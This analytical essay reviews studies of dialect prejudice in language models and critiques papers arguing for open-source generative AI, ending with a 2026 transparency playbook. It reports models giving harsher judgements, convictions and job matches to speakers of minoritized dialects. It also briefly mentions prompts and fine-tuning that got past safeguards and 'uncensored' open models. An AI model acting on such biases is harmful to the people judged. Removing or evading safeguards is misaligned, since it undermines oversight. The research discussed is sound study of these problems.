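The main comparison has weaknesses. Jamaican speakers rated the replies to Jamaican messages, and American speakers rated the replies to American ones. The two groups may use the scale differently, although native speakers are the right people to recognise stereotypes about themselves. Someone who writes Standard American English may also struggle to think of a stereotype about it, and so give a low score almost automatically. All the raters also knew that ChatGPT had written the replies and that the study was looking for stereotypes and demeaning content.

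Fleisig and colleagues could have reduced this problem by giving every group a few identical replies to rate, to check whether some groups rated more harshly. The imitation results are less affected by it, because the same people rated all three kinds of reply. This makes them more reliable than the headline gaps, even though they rest on fewer ratings.

The other weakness is that the messages differed in more than dialect. Both sets of standard messages came from Reddit, but none of the minoritized ones did, and most of those were letters or other correspondence, often about family. In a sample from the survey, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a Jamaican letter by making up news about the writer's mother and several other relatives. A reply like that could seem condescending or confused in any variety of English. The researchers had wanted to use Twitter for all the messages, but the company cut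 off researchers' access to its data.

Many raters also lived in Europe or North America, where Prolific mainly operates, so a Nigerian in London may have represented Nigerians in Lagos. The gaps may still be real, but because of these problems it is impossible to tell how much of the 25 per cent is due to dialect.

### Covert prejudice

Researchers can avoid comparing different messages by writing the same message in two varieties of English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this with African American and Standard American English. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, they asked several models, without mentioning race, to describe the person who would say each sentence.

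The models gave strongly negative descriptions of speakers of African American English, yet used words such as "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans. They also matched the speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 62.1 per cent of the others. In an imaginary murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 22.8 per cent of the others. The trials contained almost no facts, but because the content was held constant, the differences are hard to attribute to anything but dialect.

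This may explain why African American English did relatively well on stereotyping in the ChatGPT study. Hofmann's team studied what a model concludes about a speaker, while Smith's studied how native speakers rated its replies. A model could reply politely to someone and still rank that person low for a job. Native speakers' ratings of the reply would not show this, so good ratings don't guarantee fair treatment.

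### What studies of newer models find

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now. Later studies have mostly followed Hofmann's approach and still found prejudice against some dialects in the newer models they tested.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He gave them matching texts in Standard American and African American English and asked yes-or-no questions about each. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the African American version professional in tone and 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable. The gap in professionalism may partly reflect the use of "professional" to mean "in standard English", but that doesn't excuse the gap in hireability, which is a judgement about a person. Törnberg used only 35 pairs of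 short texts and added the dialect features himself, so real writing might produce smaller gaps.

In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a text, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. He suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors usually look for, but not dialect bias.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found similar prejudice against writers of seven dialects, including Bavarian. They showed ten models, among them GPT-5 Mini, a text in dialect and the same text in standard German, then asked which writer suited which job or description. On education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice in about 95 per cent of its decisions, for instance by assigning farm work to the dialect writer and psychiatry to the other.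 Because it had to treat the two writers differently, even a slight leaning could produce a figure that high. But the models generally reacted more negatively to dialect than to standard German full of random errors, which suggests they were not just penalising unfamiliar text.

Two of their other results are relevant to the ChatGPT study. Explicitly telling a model that someone writes in dialect usually made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann's team found that models described African Americans favorably when race was explicit. Developers have probably put more effort into reducing racism than prejudice against Bavarians. Larger models were also usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. This supports the blog post's worry about larger models better than the GPT-4 result does, but it doesn't show whether newer models are worse than older ones.

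The prejudice differs across minoritized varieties. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They measured how readily the models linked 260 sentences in four varieties to adjectives a landlord or neighbour might use. The models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than Standard American English, but linked Nigerian Standard English to fewer. All the effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation or less, and a language model had written the Nigerian sentences. Even so, grouping varieties under a single label such as "Nigerian English" can evidently hide opposite results.

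There is less evidence on how newer models reply. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models preferred to continue African American English text in Standard American English, especially after phrases like "ain't nobody". GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. The researchers reduced this preference without retraining the models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models imitated the dialect, they filled the text with stereotypes about Black people's upbringing, phrased in very positive terms. A check for hostile language would probably miss these stereotypes.

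These studies make it likely that dialect still affects how models judge people. None of them repeats the main test from 2024, in which native speakers rated ordinary replies to their own messages, so it is unclear whether current chatbots still sound more demeaning or condescending to Jamaican or Indian users.

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) connects this work to Smith's research on gender. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version used phrasing that earlier research had found more common among women, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and the other used phrasing more common among men. Four older models tended to give plainer, less formal replies to the first version. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name made no difference. So phrasing can act as a proxy for gender,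 much as phone data can in lending. It is unclear whether this disadvantages women, since a plainer email is often better. The loss of formality could matter more in a job application, but the researchers didn't test whether employers would notice.

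## The case for open-source generative AI

Some of the dialect research was possible only because the researchers could download the models. The team that weakened six models' preference for Standard American English did so by adjusting the models' internal activity, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done with ChatGPT. Smith co-wrote two 2024 papers arguing that developers should make more of their models available to download.

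Francisco Eiras, of the University of Oxford, is the first author of two papers on open-source generative AI. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) deals with AI of roughly the kind that existed at the time. A longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), adds a case for releasing far more capable systems.

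Smith is one of 24 authors of the shorter paper and one of 25 of the longer. Both papers carry a note that the authors don't necessarily agree on every point, and neither lists who contributed what, so the argument isn't necessarily Smith's personal view. Meta gave travel grants and organised the workshop where the work began. The authors state that Meta had no editorial input, but the company was releasing its Llama models at the time and had an interest in the conclusion.

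### What "open" means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. An open-source model also comes with enough of its code, data and documentation for others to study, change and reuse it, and a licence that allows them to. People disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

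Meta's Llama 2 is open in some ways and closed in others. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, is much closer to open source.

| Component | Llama 2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, with restrictions | Public, no restrictions |
| Code for running the model | Public, with restrictions | Public, no restrictions |
| Code for the main training | Private | Public, no restrictions |
| Data for the main training | Private | Public, no restrictions |

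Eiras and colleagues give a licence one point for each of five freedoms: to use the component in research, to use it commercially, to modify it as desired, to copyright work derived from it, and to release that work under a different licence. Llama 2's licence scores three. It gets no points for modification or relicensing, and it allows commercial use only by services with up to 700 million monthly users. Eiras and colleagues then grade every component of a model from 1 (private) to 5 (public without restrictions).

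Grading the parts separately is sensible, but the grades are coarse. A licence used by Cohere also scores 3, although it bans commercial use, so a start-up couldn't tell from the score whether it may sell its product. Weights that customers never see and can use only through a paid online service get a 2 and count as "semi-open".

The shorter paper grades 40 language models and the longer one 45, chosen mainly for high user ratings, citations or downloads. Model weights and the code for running models were split fairly evenly between open and closed. Training data and safety tests were mostly closed.

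In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues also report that open models performed worse, and that the most open ones, such as Pythia and T5, performed worst. Their table doesn't quite support the second claim. Meta's first Llama, whose training code was private, has the lowest user rating, 804. Age also matters in this comparison, since T5 dates from 2019. The open-weight Llama 3 scored 1,210, only 49 points below GPT-4. On the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 57 per cent of the time.

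### What openness makes possible

The papers divide the development of generative AI into three stages, defined by adoption and technical progress rather than dates. In the near term, people experiment with existing technology. In the mid term, its use spreads and developers scale it up, so capabilities grow along a predictable curve. The long term begins with an advance that makes AI dramatically more capable.

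Eiras and colleagues argue that the benefits of open-source generative AI outweigh its risks in the near and mid term. They reason that the benefits are large, that closed models carry many of the same risks, and that society can manage the risks that remain.

Open-source models benefit research because people who have a model's weights can examine how it works and repeat each other's experiments. In their ChatGPT study, Smith and her colleagues had no data on GPT-3.5's training, so they could only suggest why it treated some varieties of English differently.

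People can also adapt an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data, as developers did to make Latxa for Basque and LeoLM for German. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company. Rival firms can host the same model and compete on price, and no supplier can withdraw it. Eiras and colleagues concede that free weights still cost money to run and that large organisations are best placed to save.

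Many of these benefits require more than weights. Unless they state otherwise, Eiras and colleagues use "open source" to mean that every component is public, which was true of few leading models. Someone with only Llama 2's weights can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, but can't search its training data for stereotypes or copyrighted books. An open-weight release therefore brings most of the risk of full openness but only part of the benefit. Eiras and colleagues respond by urging developers to publish their training data and safety tests too, which would help if developers did so.

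Some of the benefits don't require a public release. A 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, which both papers cite, looked at other ways to achieve the aims of open source. For instance, a company could give vetted researchers deep access to a closed model. This would work less well for adaptation, which is probably the best reason to release weights, since a small language community would need the company's permission and could lose it at any time.

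### Do closed models carry the same risks?

People can get harmful output from closed models too. Eiras and colleagues cite studies in which researchers got past safeguards by carefully designing prompts or by fine-tuning closed models through the companies' own services. Closed weights can also leak, as they did when an early customer of the French company Mistral passed on one of its models.

But open and closed models can pose the same kinds of risk to different degrees. Eiras and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which closed models had fewer safety problems. A company that runs a closed model can also fix a fault or cut off a user, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users have also fine-tuned open models into "uncensored" versions that follow any instruction.

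The papers list both as real drawbacks. Eiras and colleagues reply that closed safeguards are weak as well, that open ones will improve, and that developers and hosting sites should adopt careful release policies. In the longer paper they add that attackers will lose interest in old open models as better closed ones appear. This last point is unconvincing because they describe the newer closed models as better monitored, which gives attackers a reason to prefer the old open ones. An old model also stays as capable as it was, though defences against it may improve.

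### Managing the remaining risks

The longer paper separates risks that arise mainly online from those that depend on physical materials. Eiras and colleagues argue that the hard part of making weapons is getting controlled materials and equipment, and that most of the information is available elsewhere, so a model adds little. Large-scale fraud or disinformation leaves traces in accounts and network traffic, which security teams already look for. Eiras and colleagues rate existing safeguards against each threat from "good" to "excellent", but don't explain how they arrived at the ratings.

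They also expect open models to add little to the risk of cyber-attacks. They argue that models are poor at inventing anything far from their training data, and that there was no evidence AI could discover new, exploitable software flaws. They consider AI even less useful for making biological weapons. However, they are more cautious about specialised biology tools and want developers to limit access to them where possible.

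They therefore want governments to regulate the misuse of models but not the development of open ones, and to protect developers from liability for other people's misuse unless the model encourages it. Safety testing before release would be good practice but voluntary. Most respondents to Smith's later survey of product teams did no adversarial testing, which gives some reason to doubt that voluntary testing is enough. However, few of them were probably releasing their own models.

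The longer paper's summary chart lists twelve benefits and two drawbacks. The authors don't estimate the size of any item, and one serious, irreversible harm could outweigh many smaller benefits, so the count doesn't show whether open models do more good than harm. The authors rightly compare a world with open models to a world without them that still has closed models and search engines. For a model like Llama 2, the added risk was probably small and their conclusion reasonable.

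### The argument in late 2026

The benefits look larger now. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on a report by the model-hosting site Hugging Face, Chinese developers make most of the site's most popular open models. People have built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and this is good evidence for the claim about adaptation.

Competition has also increased. In one test of web design, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the US company Anthropic. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two newer Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the US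 strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight Chinese models.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo.
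- The Hugging Face report puts the lag of the leading open models at two to five months.
- A Mozilla report puts China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap for Chinese models could reach nine months, partly because of export controls.

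A short lag helps users but weakens the argument about risk. Eiras and colleagues had seen no evidence that AI could discover new, exploitable software flaws, but later in 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found one in SQLite, a widely used database program.

If open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones at hacking, people will soon be able to download an equivalent of today's best closed models and remove its safeguards. This is a rough guess, because the lag is measured on general benchmarks and may not apply to hacking. Defenders would have the same models, and Eiras and colleagues expect open models to help make systems more secure. But defenders have to repair every system they run, because an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot to update.

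The premise that society can manage the remaining risks is therefore weaker for cyber-attacks than it was when the papers were published. The argument about weapons materials is less affected, because skill with software doesn't supply materials. In the shorter paper, Eiras and colleagues ask for a new risk assessment if disruptive changes overturn their assumptions, and this looks like such a change. It is a strong reason to test each new model for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the weights, and to ask whether that testing should stay voluntary, though it is no reason to regret releasing Llama 2.

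### The long-term case

The longer paper makes a separate argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Eiras and colleagues define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks. Leading models arguably meet that definition already, but the authors mean a system far more capable than the models of 2024. They call the discussion highly speculative. Their argument depends on whether AGI arrives before or after "technical alignment", meaning that a system behaves as its creators and providers intend.

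Eiras and colleagues think that if AGI arrives first, it will hardly matter whether it is open, because nobody could contain an uncontrollable system. Before then, openness would help by letting more researchers work on alignment and by revealing failures early, but it could also help people build AGI sooner. They note that companies have incentives to increase capabilities while academics have focused more on safety, which suggests that openness would mostly help safety, although companies can build on open models too.

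If alignment comes first, the danger comes from whoever controls the system. A company or government with the only aligned AGI would be very hard to hold in check. Eiras and colleagues argue that if everyone had an aligned AGI, regulators could use theirs to monitor companies, and consumers could use theirs to protect themselves.

The worry about concentrated power is serious, but releasing models openly might not solve it. A system that reliably obeys its user would obey a terrorist as well as a regulator, so open release would keep power balanced only if defending is about as easy as attacking, which the paper doesn't show. A consumer group with a company's model weights but a thousandth of its computing power also wouldn't be the company's equal. The authors' claim that open-source models are "key to avoiding existential risk" is much stronger than their argument for it.

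### The 2026 transparency playbook

Smith has since written about openness without taking a side. Smith and Luka (2026), in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a playbook for business leaders published in May, state that it is not "a debate on open vs. closed models". Their subject is transparency, the extent to which the people who build, use or oversee an AI system can understand it. They divide it into five dimensions, which the table applies to a lending app. (The example is not theirs.)

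| Dimension | Meaning | In a lending app |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | People know that AI is involved | The applicant knows that a model scores her |
| Explainability | Someone can give a clear reason for a result | Staff can tell her why her loan is small |
| Interpretability | People can follow the model's inner workings | An engineer can trace how it produced the score |
| Openness | The organisation shares how it built and runs the system | The lender publishes which phone data it uses |
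| Accessibility | Everyone concerned can understand the information | The explanation is in a language she reads |

Openness here means sharing information, which a company can do without releasing a model's weights. For example, the developer of a closed model could publish a full account of its training data. Llama 2 has public weights, but its training data is private.

This suits the playbook's readers, most of whom build on other companies' models and, like the product managers in Smith's interviews, can't see inside them. Smith and Luka advise them to consider transparency when choosing a supplier. They say open models offer more visibility, customisation and control over data, while closed ones offer convenience and strong general performance. They also accept that preventing misuse can be a legitimate reason to withhold information, whereas the 2024 papers put more emphasis on exaggerated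 fears.

Google funded the playbook, and Microsoft supported some of the research behind it. Both companies appear in it as examples of good practice, and some of their employees gave feedback on drafts. Google keeps its leading models closed, so a playbook that avoids the open-source debate suits it, much as the 2024 papers suited Meta. There is no evidence that either company influenced the conclusions.

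Smith and Luka use the Apple Card as a cautionary tale and write that Apple and its bank couldn't justify the credit limits. They cite the New York regulator's report but leave out its finding that comparable women and men generally had similar outcomes. That finding would have helped their case, because it shows that a lender can lose people's trust over decisions it could have defended.

For the playbook, Smith's initiative surveyed 400 end users, developers and policymakers around the world. When asked about transparency needs, 73 per cent chose accuracy, the most common answer, and 49 per cent chose privacy, the next most common. Respondents could evidently choose more than one need, since these figures total more than 100 per cent, so the share who put accuracy first may not be 73 per cent.

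Only 32 per cent of the end users had ever opened a model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, performance and limits. Smith and Luka don't explain how they recruited respondents or how many were end users, so this figure may not hold for users in general. The true share could well be lower, since people who answer a survey about AI transparency are probably more interested in it than most. The end users prioritised sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system is. A company can build all of these into a product without releasing the model's weights.
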